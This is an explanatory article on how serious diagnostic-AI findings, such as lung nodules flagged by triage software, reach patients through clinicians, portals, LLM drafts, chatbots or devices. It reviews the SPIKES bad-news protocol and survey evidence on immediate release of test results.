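# Who should tell the patient when diagnostic AI delivers serious findings

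## By what routes can a serious AI finding reach a patient?

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses medical data, such as X-rays, photographs of the retina, heart rhythms or blood values, for signs of disease. Some findings are serious, such as a shadow on the lung that may be a tumour, or eye damage that threatens sight. Until recently, patients usually heard such news from the doctor who had ordered the test. They may now instead read the result on a website, receive an explanation drafted by a computer program, put questions to a chatbot, or get the answer on the spot from the testing device. Doctors, patients and regulators disagree about which of these routes are acceptable for serious news.

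### An X-ray in Glasgow

NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Patient hails ‘incredible’ use of AI to speed up detection* describes the case of Diane McCallum, 60, whose general practitioner (GP) sent her for a chest X-ray because of a persistent cough. She had the X-ray at about 3.30 in the afternoon. A program called qXR, from the company Qure.ai, marked the image as abnormal, which moved it into a priority queue for a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans. McCallum got a phone call at 9.15 the next morning, from the radiologist according to STV News' *Gran's lung cancer detected early using AI-powered X-ray*. She learned that something had shown up and that she needed a CT scan, which uses X-rays to build a cross-sectional picture. The CT helped to confirm early-stage lung cancer. A consultant, John MacLay, explained to her that it was localised, and surgeons removed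 the upper lobe of her right lung.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how X-rays were processed and reported in a trial of the same software, qXR, at five English hospital trusts. The hospital replaced the patient's identifying details with a code and sent the image to qXR over the internet. The program checked for 29 kinds of abnormality and returned the image with suspicious areas marked and labels for what it had detected. When prioritisation was switched on, an abnormal image also triggered an alert on the radiology staff's worklist. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer then looked at the image with the AI's marks in view and wrote the report. They could overrule the marks, and staff said they dismissed most of the false ones quickly. A patient whose AI flag is dismissed in this way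 gets a normal report and has no particular reason to know about the flag.

McCallum credits the AI for how quickly everything happened. The English trial, which analysed more than 93,000 X-rays, found that letting the software reorder the queue did not significantly change the time to a CT or a diagnosis. Glasgow is running its own trial. McCallum's story is a good guide to the order of the steps, but not to how fast they usually happen.

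### Four acts of telling

McCallum learned of her cancer in stages, from two people, days apart. Telling a patient involves four acts: announcing the result, explaining what it means, answering the patient's reaction, and arranging the next step. The radiologist called to tell her about an abnormality and arrange a CT. Nobody knew that morning what the abnormality was, so the explanation had to wait for MacLay, and for a few days McCallum knew only that her X-ray was abnormal.

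*SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000), which set out a six-step protocol for breaking bad news, similarly divided the conversation into four goals: finding out what the patient knows and is ready to hear, giving intelligible information, supporting the patient, and agreeing on a plan. Announcing the news was not a separate goal, and did not need to be, because the protocol assumed that the patient would learn it in the interview, from the physician who would also do everything else.

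Announcing a finding and explaining it are more clearly separate acts when the news arrives on a screen. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) reproduces a real report on a brain scan of one of its authors, who has lived with a slow-growing malignant tumour for more than a decade. The report describes a new bright area in terms few patients would know and calls it "suspicious for tumor progression". It reached her when the radiologist signed it, before she had an explanation or a date for any phone call from her oncologist. The paper mentions no AI in the reading of that scan, but AI would have changed little for her, since the report would have reached her the same way whoever or whatever first noticed the bright area.

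Arranging the next step is easy to overlook. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* reports that 50 to 60 percent of American patients with incidental lung nodules (small spots that turn up on a scan done for another reason) do not get the follow-up that guidelines recommend. The causes it lists include breakdowns in communication between clinicians and uncertainty about whose job the follow-up is.

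### Flags, findings, diagnoses and prognoses

Baile and colleagues defined bad news as information that "adversely and seriously affects an individual's view of his or her future". Here, a serious finding is a test result that would do this if it were true. The definition includes that condition because much AI output is unconfirmed. Whether a result counts as serious also depends on the patient. Baile and colleagues give the example of a woman with back pain who expects to be told she has a muscle strain and learns instead that her breast cancer has come back. A patient who had feared a recurrence for months would take the same news differently. A software threshold therefore cannot settle how bad a finding is for the person who receives it.

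A flag is the AI output that marks a case as suspicious before anyone has confirmed it. The simplest flag only sets the case's place in a queue. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the American device regulator's catalogue, has a category for software that notifies clinicians of urgent images to review and gives them nothing else from its analysis. Other programs, such as qXR, also show where the suspicious area is on the image.

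Once a clinician agrees that something is there, it becomes a finding, such as a nodule in the right upper lung. A finding describes what is on the scan but not what caused it. According to *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*, nodules appear on about a third of chest CTs, and over 95 percent of them are benign.

A diagnosis is the conclusion that a patient has a disease, after whatever confirmation medicine requires. *A Case Series From a Multicentric Study* (Koksal, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 35-year-old man who had never smoked and felt well at his annual health check. The AI flagged a nodule on his chest X-ray, and a reviewing clinician agreed that it needed a closer look. CT showed a mass with spiky edges, and a biopsy (a tissue sample) showed adenocarcinoma, a common form of lung cancer. Until the biopsy, nobody could have truthfully told him that he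 had cancer. The paper reports five cases, all of them patients whose flags turned out to be right, and its authors include a Qure.ai employee.

Larger numbers give a better sense of the distance from finding to diagnosis. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports on 41 hospitals in Central and Eastern Europe where software flagged X-rays, radiologists reviewed them, and CT, biopsy or other tests followed for the suspicious ones. Out of 494,688 X-rays the hospitals selected 4,288 for follow-up and found 209 new cancers. Even after human review, then, about one selected examination in twenty ended in a new cancer diagnosis. (The matching figure for the software alone, the share of flagged people who truly have the condition, is its positive predictive value, or PPV.)

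Prognosis is the forecast of how a disease will progress. The Glasgow health board puts five-year survival at more than 65 percent for lung cancer caught at stage 1 and less than 5 percent at stage 4, so a patient who knows her diagnosis but not the stage still lacks most of what she wants to know.

Real reports mix these levels. "Suspicious for tumor progression" combines a finding with a guess at the diagnosis, and a frightened reader may well mistake it for the diagnosis itself.

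### AI that finds and AI that explains

Most AI that looks for disease is assistive, so its output goes to a clinician, who decides what it means. US regulations define some products this way. Under the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the program supplies information about a lesion, and the clinical user decides on diagnosis and care.

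Autonomous AI is AI authorised to issue a result without a clinician reading the case first. The standard example is an eye test for people with diabetes, in which a camera photographs the retina and software checks the picture for signs of diabetic damage. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) lists it as a service that needs no physician to interpret the image or write the report.

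The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording billing codes that was revised in May 2026, has a third class between these two. It calls software "augmentative" when the program computes something like a risk score and leaves the interpretation to others. For deciding who tells the patient, augmentative software can count as assistive, since its output still goes through a clinician before reaching the patient. The guide also splits autonomous software into three levels. At the first, the software makes a recommendation that a clinician accepts or rejects. At the second, the software goes ahead unless a clinician stops it in time. At the third, it starts the next medical step itself and continues until someone intervenes. These categories concern medical decisions, so a fully autonomous test can still pass its result to a nurse, who tells the patient in person.

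Explaining a finding is a different job from detecting it, and a different kind of AI does it. A large language model (LLM) is AI that produces text, and hospitals and patients use LLMs to put results into plain words or to answer questions about them. A case may involve either kind of AI, both or neither. AI helped find McCallum's tumour, and people did all the explaining. A result that a pathologist reached with a microscope and no software may reach the patient through an LLM. "AI told the patient" could describe either job, so it helps to ask which one is meant.

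Disclosure, or telling the patient the result, is also separate from telling the patient that AI took part, which could be called an AI notice. In the BBC's *AI cancer diagnosis 'might have saved my life'*, a Surrey woman whose X-ray had gone through an AI tool learned that doctors had spotted something suspicious on her lungs, with no mention of AI. McCallum got the notice first, from a hospital poster about the trial. The English hospitals also put up notices and let patients opt out, which one person did. A radiologist in Belgium interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) hesitated to bring AI into clinical reports at all.

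### The five routes

The oldest route is a clinician who speaks to the patient in person or by phone. Traditionally this was the doctor who ordered the test, but *Patients’ and Providers’ Preferences and Perceptions for Imaging Information for Patients* describes radiology departments increasingly sending results directly to patients, amid continuing controversy over how patients should get them.

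The second route is the patient portal alone. A portal is a website or app where patients see their own medical record, including test results. Many American organisations now practise immediate release, posting a result as soon as it is final, whether or not a clinician has seen it. They do so largely because of a federal rule against "information blocking" (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). The patient typically opens a document that one doctor wrote for another. Ross and colleagues want portals to distinguish notices of new results from notices of care team messages, so that a patient can ignore the first and wait for the second.

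With a reviewed draft, an LLM uses the report to write an explanation for the patient. A clinician then checks it, edits it as needed and sends it as a message from the clinic, usually through the same portal.

Patient-facing chatbots have no such check on each reply. Epic, an American maker of medical-record software, offers an assistant called Emmie in its patient portal, MyChart. Emmie can use visit notes, lab results and past messages to help patients interpret the information in their account. Patients can also copy a report into a general-purpose chatbot, which then has only the pasted text to work from.

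The last route is a device or autonomous test that gives its own result. The setting makes a large difference. The diabetic eye test happens in a clinic with staff in the room, but a watch may warn its wearer of an irregular heartbeat at home, at night, when nobody else is there.

| Route | Who speaks | Who has checked | Who can answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, in person or by phone | A doctor or nurse | The clinician, or the colleague who read the scan | The clinician, during the conversation |
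| Portal alone | Nobody; the patient reads the report | The specialist who signed it, but perhaps not the doctor who ordered the test | Nobody, until the patient reaches the clinic or the clinic calls |
| Reviewed draft | A clinician, in words that an LLM drafted | The clinician who sends it | The clinician, by message or appointment |
| Patient-facing chatbot | An LLM | Nobody checks each reply | The chatbot, at any hour |
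| Device or autonomous test | The device, or staff who pass on its result | No clinician has read the case | Staff, if the test takes place in a clinic |

A finding can reach the same patient by more than one of the routes in the table. Someone might open a report in the portal at six in the evening, paste it into a chatbot ten minutes later and get a phone call from the clinic the next morning. By then the patient already knows the finding, so the doctor has to find out what they have read, including the chatbot's interpretation, before she can start explaining.

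## What do protocols for bad news ask of the person who tells?

SPIKES, a protocol that Baile and colleagues published in 2000 and that many medical schools now teach, has six steps. In the second, the person giving the news asks patients what they already know before telling them anything new. Its premise is that doctors tell patients the truth, which most American doctors thought they should not do as late as the 1960s.

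### From concealment to candour

In 1672 the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered the idea of telling patients the truth, but decided that it might endanger medical practice and would not catch on, according to *Talking to patients about cancer*, a 1996 editorial in the British medical journal BMJ. In 1961 Oken published a survey of American doctors in which 90 percent preferred not to tell a cancer patient the diagnosis. Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell. Doctors who believed in candour may have been more likely to reply, but the shift was real, because even if everyone who did not reply favoured silence, more than a third of the staff would have preferred to tell.

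In both surveys, doctors based their policy mainly on clinical experience, yet the two generations reached opposite conclusions. Novack and colleagues complained that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction rather than properly designed studies. Baile and colleagues point out that doctors kept silent in years when treatment could do little for cancer, and that better treatment has made it easier to offer hope along with the diagnosis. They also cite a 1982 survey of 1,251 Americans, in which 96 percent would want to be told of a cancer diagnosis and 85 percent would want a realistic estimate of the time they had left if the outlook was grave.

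Candour raised the question of how to deliver bad news. Igde, Oskay-Özcelik and colleagues (2026) recall in *Breaking Bad News* that Robert Buckman, a Toronto oncologist who later co-wrote SPIKES, was calling for communication training in 1984. SPIKES also uses his definition of bad news. *Psychosocial Oncology* (2005), an article on the protocol, draws a practical rule from that definition: "Before you tell, ask". The impact of the news depends on what the patient was expecting, so the clinician should find that out first.

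### The six steps

The first step Baile and colleagues describe is setting up the conversation. They advise the clinician to rehearse it, find a private room or at least draw the curtains around the bed, and silence the pager. Patients choose whether to have someone with them. The clinician sits down, which relaxes the patient and shows that the clinician won't rush, and mentions any time limit at the start.

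In the Perception step, the clinician finds out what the patient understands by asking an open question such as "What is your understanding of the reasons we did the MRI?" The answer shows which misunderstandings need correcting and whether the patient is in denial or expects too much from treatment.

The clinician uses the invitation to find out how much the patient wants to hear. Baile and colleagues suggest asking, "How would you like me to give the information about the test results?" A patient may want all the details, or only a brief outline of the results and more time on the treatment plan.

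The clinician gives the news only at the fourth step, knowledge. The clinician starts with a short warning, such as "Unfortunately I've got some bad news to tell you", which may lessen the shock and make what follows easier to take in. After that, the clinician uses everyday words ("spread", not "metastasized"), gives the facts in small pieces, and checks after every few that the patient has understood. Baile and colleagues warn against being too blunt, which tends to leave patients isolated and later angry. They also say to avoid "There is nothing more we can do for you", because a patient who cannot be cured may still want good pain control.

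The next step is to respond to the patient's emotion by noticing it, identifying it, working out its cause, and showing the patient that the clinician has connected the two. In the worked example, a doctor explains that chemotherapy does not seem to be working and the tumour has grown. When the patient cries, the doctor moves his chair closer, offers a tissue, pauses, and says "I know that this isn't what you wanted to hear." If the patient goes silent, the clinician should ask a question before offering sympathy, so as not to sympathise with the wrong feeling. The clinician should respond to emotion before giving more facts, because a patient feeling a strong emotion will find it hard to discuss anything else. When Baile and colleagues polled doctors at a 1998 cancer conference, 52 percent expected responding to emotion to be the hardest step, while only 2 percent chose the setting.

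The last step is strategy and summary. The clinician asks whether the patient is ready to discuss treatment, sets out the options, agrees on a plan with them and checks for misunderstandings, since patients often overestimate what a treatment can do. Patients with a clear plan are less likely to feel anxious and uncertain.

Not every conversation needs all six steps, but they are meant to be followed in order. CancerNetwork's *SPIKES six point protocol helps physicians break bad news cancer patients* quotes Buckman as saying the purpose is "to put space between us (the messenger) and the message". A doctor who manages this can be on the patient's side even when the news is terrible.

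### The patient who would rather not know

Unlike the other steps, the invitation lets the patient say no. Baile and colleagues call shunning information "a valid psychological coping mechanism" and note that it may become more common as the illness gets worse. Someone who declines the details may still take part in treatment. The clinician should then offer to answer questions later or to talk to a relative or friend.

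Ethicists and lawyers call this choice the right not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which binds the countries that ratified it, entitles people to know any information collected about their health and protects a wish not to be informed. It lets national law restrict either right in exceptional cases, in the patient's interest.

A patient's right not to know differs from the silence of Oken's doctors in 1961 because the patient chooses it. A patient's refusal also does not conflict with the North American rule, described by Baile and colleagues, that doctors may not withhold information merely because they suspect it will do harm. A stronger objection to the right is that people cannot decide freely about treatment without knowing what is wrong with them, so it undermines the autonomy it appeals to. Part of the answer is that patients can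 choose how much to hear. A patient can agree to an operation knowing that a growth must come out, without hearing the survival figures, and can ask for those a month later. This answer is weaker when the patient wants to hear nothing at all about a tumour that surgeons could still cure, because the tumour may be incurable by the time the patient is ready.

A doctor who has the result and asks how much the patient wants to know has also revealed that there is something to know. Baile and colleagues suggest discussing disclosure when ordering the test, before there is a result for the question to give away. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, extend the idea to patient portals. They recommend asking patients how they want to receive results, teaching them to set their portal preferences, and encouraging anxious patients to name someone else to look on their behalf.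 If this conversation has not happened before the test, patients whose results are released immediately lose the chance to choose how they receive them.

### What training changes in doctors, and in patients

Baile and colleagues acknowledged that they had not derived SPIKES entirely from data and did not yet know whether patients would find it useful. Their evidence was that doctors felt more confident after workshops.

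Randomised trials have since tested communication courses in cancer care more broadly. Cochrane's *Do courses aimed at improving the way healthcare professionals communicate with people* covers 17 of these trials, involving 1,240 doctors, nurses and other staff. Training probably makes clinicians slightly more empathetic, with an average gain of 0.18 of a standard deviation. Trained staff may also be less likely to recite facts without responding to the person in front of them. They were no better at drawing out patients' concerns or giving appropriate information. Cochrane found no evidence that training improved patients' mental or physical health or their satisfaction, but much of the evidence on patients was of very low certainty, so this does not show that training has no benefit for them. If training changes clinicians' behaviour only slightly, it would take a large trial to detect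 any effect on patients' anxiety weeks later.

Longer courses can change behaviour more. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a review, describes a Belgian trial in which 80 radiotherapy staff either took a 38-hour programme or went on a waiting list. With actors playing patients, the trained staff showed about four times as much empathy in what they said. Some of the improvement carried over into real consultations, but the effects on patients were less consistent.

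Outside trials, *Differences in the Communication of Cancer Diagnoses by Different Health Professionals* found that patients who were happier with how their oncologist communicated also reported less depression and anxiety. The study also linked a good prognosis to less depression. Because patients may think better of a doctor who brings better news, prognosis could explain part of the association.

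Emergency departments have even less evidence to guide them. Johnson, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding delivery of bad news in the emergency department*, found 36 evaluations of training in delivering bad news there. Most measured how confident or comfortable clinicians felt, usually by asking them. Five had observers rate the clinicians' competence, always in role play or simulation. None measured any outcomes in patients or relatives.

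A clinician's confidence is a poor guide to how well the conversation went. In *Greek Physicians’ Skills and Factors Affecting Breaking Bad News to Cancer Patients* (Goumas, Dardavesis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 633 physicians, three quarters rated their own ability as good or very good. But about 11 percent had formal training, nearly half had learned from their own mistakes, and only half held the conversation somewhere private and comfortable. Patients can judge these conversations more harshly. When Igde and colleagues asked 249 women in Berlin with gynaecological or breast cancer about the conversation in which they received their worst news, just under half were satisfied with it, and 38 percent were satisfied with the doctor's empathy.

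The same Berlin survey gives some support to the setting step. Of the satisfied women, 57 percent had been invited to bring someone they trusted, compared with 18 percent of the dissatisfied women. Women with bad memories of the day may also remember its details less favorably, so the survey cannot establish that the invitation made women more satisfied. The women rated the doctor's professional competence as more important than empathy, but only by about one point on a ten-point scale.

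### Scripts, families and crowded wards

Protocols that teach empathy in steps may teach people only to sound empathetic. *Evaluating the use of artificial intelligence and human guidance* (Armstrong, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from 41 British doctors and eight lay representatives on two sets of advice about breaking bad news, one from a discussion among people and one from ChatGPT. A respiratory physician wrote that commenting on patients' emotions irritates some of them, particularly when the news is a surprise. A cancer specialist thought that a stock line such as "I can see this is very upsetting" could inflame a difficult consultation if a less experienced doctor used it out of context. The SPIKES protocol gives almost the same line as an example. One lay representative said that even asking patients what they know might feel like an interrogation.

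Baile and colleagues have a fair reply, since they wanted clinicians to follow the patient's reactions and not a "rigid recipe". But that defends the protocol as written better than it defends the way people learn it. In the few emergency department studies where observers scored trainees, they usually used a checklist based on the protocol just taught, which rewards a trainee for getting through the steps.

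Another criticism is that SPIKES assumes a Western idea of the patient as someone who hears the news and decides alone. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, only 28 percent of the Korean Americans and 41 percent of the Mexican Americans thought that patients themselves should decide about life support, compared with 60 to 65 percent of the African Americans and European Americans. Many in the first two groups thought the family should decide. Half of the Greek physicians preferred to give bad news to the family first.

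At the invitation step of SPIKES, a clinician can ask whether the patient wants the information or would prefer the family to handle it, which *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* also recommends. Clinicians elsewhere, including in Germany and the Middle East, have adapted the protocol. But the patient still has to answer, so where the custom is to tell the son before the mother, a doctor who follows SPIKES has to break with it at least long enough to ask her. I would not call that neutral between cultures, but it seems the least bad option, because guessing a patient's wishes from her ethnicity would be worse.

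SPIKES came from oncology, where a doctor can often plan the meeting and may have known the patient for months. Johnson and colleagues found it was also the protocol most often cited for emergency departments, where the clinician has usually just met the patient and may have neither a quiet room nor a full set of results. They cite figures showing that in some health systems as many as half of all cancer diagnoses are identified in emergency departments. Supporters of SPIKES can point to versions of it for emergency medicine, but training can't give a doctor a private room or more time.

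### By telephone

Many clinicians believe bad news should not be given by phone. *Self-assessment of residents in breaking bad news*, a 2021 survey of 240 trainee doctors using a Persian version of SPIKES, found that this was the rule they reported following most, at 98.9 percent. The evidence for the rule is weaker than its popularity suggests.

*The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person* (Mueller, Beck and colleagues, 2023) reviews 11 comparisons of the two methods. Four concern genetic tests, which tell people about a risk rather than a disease they already have. The only randomised trial among the others is Danish and involved patients with suspicious shadows in the chest. The clinic had already called them twice, once about their symptoms and first results and once about their scans, and they had then come in for an invasive test. The trial randomly assigned them to hear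 the final result by phone or in person. Four weeks later, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety or depression. The trial was not large, and its analysis included 170 of the 255 patients who entered. Another 151 patients declined to be randomised, and about 70 percent of those chose the phone.

The findings on satisfaction are more mixed. Of six observational studies of cancer diagnoses, three found patients less satisfied after a phone call, two found no difference and one found them more satisfied. That last one, a 1997 British study of breast biopsies, found that 88 percent of the women who heard by phone were satisfied, against 66 percent of those who heard in person. Of the women who were called, 84 percent had their result within a week of the biopsy, compared with 41 percent of the others. An American survey found higher satisfaction when the conversation lasted more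 than ten minutes and covered treatment options.

Giving bad news by phone may do no more harm than giving it in person, at least when the caller is good at it. In all five studies that measured distress, the people giving the news had special training in such conversations. They could also hear the patient and respond, so the results are only weak support for sending a written report.

### What a portal or a machine could supply

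Giving information is the easiest of the four SPIKES requirements for software to meet. The knowledge step needs accurate facts in plain words, a few at a time. A portal delivers the facts all at once in the specialist's vocabulary. An LLM can rephrase them, stop after each point and ask whether the reader has followed, though it may also get them wrong. It can also do much of the perception step by asking what the patient already understands. ChatGPT can evidently reproduce the theory, since 11 of the 19 principles it produced for Armstrong and colleagues matched those from the human discussion.

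Timing covers the setting and the invitation. A portal can't detect whether a patient is opening a report at home with a husband or alone on a bus. But software could handle the invitation fairly well. When the doctor orders the test, it could ask every patient whether they want the result at once, after a call from the clinic, or with someone else present, and release the result accordingly. Because everyone would be asked, the question wouldn't hint at the result. Software could also help with the wait, which can be harder on patients than the news itself. *The waiting room of uncertainty* (Kellermann, Wetterauer and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,020 articles for digital tools that prepare cancer patients for possible bad news and found none.

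Reading emotion is harder. A text chatbot cannot tell whether a patient who stops typing is crying, thinking or making tea. Voice would help, and the telephone studies suggest that a good conversation does not depend on seeing the other person's face. A portal does not respond at all. Whether sympathy comforts people who know it comes from a machine is a separate question for experiments.

Whoever carries out the strategy step needs the power to arrange care. When the Glasgow radiologist phoned Diane McCallum about her X-ray, the call also dealt with the CT scan she needed. A hospital's own chatbot could book a scan too if the hospital gave it access to the appointment system. A general-purpose chatbot that has only a pasted report can recommend a scan but cannot order one. For this step, a portal message with an appointment would do more than an hour of sympathetic conversation that ends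 in advice to call the clinic.

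## What happens when patients read a serious result before anyone explains it?

### Results that nobody passes on

SPIKES begins with a clinician who has the result and contacts the patient, but some patients with an abnormal result never hear from anyone. Casalino and colleagues reviewed more than 5,400 patient records at 23 American primary care practices. The practices had failed to tell the patient, or to record telling them, in 7.1 percent of cases, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Frequency of failure to inform patients of clinically significant outpatient test results* (2009). The review *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* reports that the same researchers found 5.3 percent of women with abnormal mammograms had still not heard after 90 days. It also describes a study of women who missed their six-month follow-up, 13 percent of whom had never been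 told that the mammogram was abnormal.

A 2015 policy of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff seven days to tell patients about an abnormal result that needs action and 14 days for one that does not. *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) examined a year of checks at all 141 VA facilities. Staff had met the deadline for 70.8 percent of 8,372 abnormal results, with facilities ranging from under 46 percent to nearly 94 percent. For abnormal chest CTs, the overall rate was 73.6 percent. These figures come from medical records, so they miss any call a doctor made but did not write down. But 8.2 percent of the 213,464 VA patients who answered a separate survey said the office never followed up to give them their results.

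Meyer and colleagues cite research in which up to 62 percent of abnormal laboratory results and 36 percent of abnormal imaging results had no timely follow-up. Both figures are the top of very wide ranges. *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’*, a study of British general practice, gives a range of 6.8 to 62 percent for laboratory tests in American research. It gives no British figure because the reviewers it relies on had found none. Patients leaving hospital are at particular risk, since about 40 percent go home with at least one result outstanding. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* opens with a child whose urine culture showed an infection, but nobody checked the result after discharge. Several days later the child was in intensive care with sepsis.

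Clinic routines can let a lost result go unnoticed. Clinicians in Flanders interviewed for *Untimely follow-up after cervical cancer screening* described a "no news is good news" approach, common among gynaecologists, of contacting patients only if something is wrong. A woman whose abnormal smear result is lost therefore hears nothing, just as a healthy woman would. British practices generally leave patients to ring for their results, which works only if they remember.

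Immediate release avoids these failures because patients get their results whether or not anyone calls them, but it is not the only remedy. In Denmark's national breast screening programme, only 0.7 percent of 35,087 women with an abnormal mammogram had no follow-up procedure within six months, according to *Socioeconomic variation in adherence to follow-up after an abnormal screening mammogram*. But a screening programme deals with one kind of test and has a set next step for every abnormal result. A nodule found on a scan ordered for another reason is much harder to keep track of.

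### The American change of April 2021

Before 2021, many American hospitals held back sensitive results so that a doctor could speak to the patient first. *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville set its delays according to how likely each test was to be misread or to cause distress. On 5 April 2021 the federal rule against information blocking took effect, and many health systems switched to releasing all results immediately. The change amounted to a natural experiment, in which researchers could compare patients before and after.

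*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study that found a fourfold increase in the number of results patients viewed before a clinician had discussed them. The rule may not explain the whole increase, since patients were already using portals more each year, and because the rule applies nationwide, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

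The best national estimate of how often patients look at results first comes from a paper by Jemar Bather of New York University and colleagues, reproduced in part in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026). The paper uses the 2024 Health Information National Trends Survey, a representative government survey of American adults. Of the 4,982 respondents who had been offered online access to their records and had had a medical test in the past year, 68.6 percent had looked at results before hearing from a clinician. Asked how well they had understood what the results showed and meant for their care, 34.9 percent of these early readers answered very well, 31.7 percent well, 26.8 percent fairly well and 6.6 percent poorly.

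Richwine and colleagues analysed the same survey with a different denominator. They found that 58 percent of everyone with a recent test result, including people with no portal access, had looked first, compared with 76 percent of people who had used their portal in the past year. Only a third of those portal users recalled being given a choice about whether to receive results before a clinician could discuss them, and nearly a fifth did not know. The true share may be higher because some patients will have forgotten a setting they once clicked through, but most people who read first do not seem to have deliberately chosen to.

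The two analyses use the same survey answers but give different impressions of how well patients understood their results. Richwine and colleagues report that 66 percent understood, because they count "fairly well" as not understanding. Counting it as understanding raises the figure to 93 percent. Both figures are based on patients' own ratings, mostly of routine tests. Only 3 percent of Richwine's sample had received a cancer diagnosis in the previous five years, so the national survey provides almost no evidence about serious findings.

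### Learning of cancer from a screen

In January 2025, Sheena Bhalla, an oncologist at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, and her colleagues sent an online survey to English-speaking patients diagnosed with cancer from 2019 to 2023. Their paper, *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses* (2026), reports that 2,412 people replied, 17 percent of those who received the survey. Most had learned of their diagnosis from their clinical team, 59 percent at a visit in person or by video and 25 percent by telephone. But 170 people, or 7 percent, had learned of it from the patient portal.

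Most of those 170 were at home when they read it, and 59 percent were alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access*. Almost half then searched the internet. Only 14 percent discussed the result with their clinical team within a day, 45 percent within three days, and 78 percent within a week. Diane McCallum in Glasgow also waited days for an explanation, but she already had her next scan arranged.

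The 7 percent figure is probably too low for current practice, because the federal rule was not in force for the first 27 of the 60 months the survey covers. Among the 361 respondents whose cancer had come back, 27 percent learned of the recurrence through the portal. That figure may be closer to current practice for people already in cancer care, because recurrences tend to be more recent than first diagnoses and patients who have regular follow-up scans know where the reports appear.

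UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026) reports that 75 percent of survey respondents would prefer to learn of a future new or recurrent cancer from a clinician, and 23 percent from the portal. Men were more likely than women to choose the portal. The survey could not include anyone who had died by January 2025, so it missed many patients who had received the worst news. Respondents were also more often over 65, white and living with a partner than those who did not reply. Patients without a partner are presumably more likely to open a report alone.

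### Portal users who want everything at once

Other surveys, however, suggest that most patients want immediate access to their results. In May 2022 Steitz and colleagues emailed patients and caregivers who had looked at test results on the portals of four American academic medical centres. Of the 8,139 people who replied, 95.7 percent wanted to keep receiving results as soon as they were available, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Among respondents whose own result had not been normal, 95.3 percent wanted this.

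Patients at a British hospital that still holds back certain results for three weeks gave almost the same answer. For *Access to Results* (2025), researchers invited the hospital's 20,000 or so portal users to fill in a survey, and 357 did. Of those, 94 percent wanted to see results before a clinician contacted them, and about 70 percent expected to worry less if they could. Views were more mixed in the long interviews the researchers then held with 22 people. Several objected on principle to anyone holding back their own information. A patient who had had cancer said the diagnosis emerged from several tests in turn, so an early result might have been misleading. One interviewee wanted immediate access but hesitated to insist on it for everybody, describing the choice as "my three weeks frustration against somebody's three weeks of total angst".

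### Patients who chose, and then changed their minds

Most surveys ask what patients would like, but patients having genetic tests for inherited cancer risk at the University of Pennsylvania Health System made a real choice. Before the test, a genetic counsellor, a specialist who helps patients understand such tests, asked each patient how they wanted to get the result. It could appear in the portal as soon as the laboratory finished, or a counsellor could look at it and tell the patient before releasing it. The ordering software had no default, so the counsellor had to record a choice.

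Bell, Pipito and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, surveyed patients who had undergone this testing. Of the 1,587 people invited, 178 (11.2 percent) replied, and the analysis covered 153. Of those, 113 (74 percent) had chosen immediate release, but only 20 of the 113 would again choose to see a result with no clinician involved. All 40 patients who had chosen to hear from a counsellor would do the same next time.

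The reversal has a more ordinary explanation than widespread regret. Counsellors telephoned everybody, usually within a couple of business days, so 52 of the 113 heard from a counsellor before opening the portal. Counsellors had also not routinely offered the option that proved most popular, a result in the portal with a message from the clinician attached. Forty-five percent of the patients who had originally chosen immediate release preferred this for the future. They still liked the portal but wanted someone to have read the result first. Of the 61 patients who read the result before hearing from anyone, 13 would choose to do so again.

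A low response rate limits what this study can prove. The respondents were mostly white, well-educated women, and nearly three quarters had a negative result. The test also reveals a risk of cancer, not cancer itself. The study does show that offering the choice is workable, since the counsellors found it easy to add to an appointment they were already holding.

### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they wanted |
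|---|---|---|---|
| Steitz and colleagues | 8,139 people who had viewed results on the portals of four US centres | 18.8% | 95.7% wanted results at once, reviewed or not |
| *Access to Results* | 357 portal users at one UK hospital | 1.8% | 94% wanted to see results before a clinician contacted them |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 2,412 cancer patients at one US centre | 17% | 75% wanted to hear of a cancer from a clinician |
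| Bell and colleagues | 153 people tested for inherited cancer risk | 11.2% | 18% of those who had chosen immediate release would choose it again |

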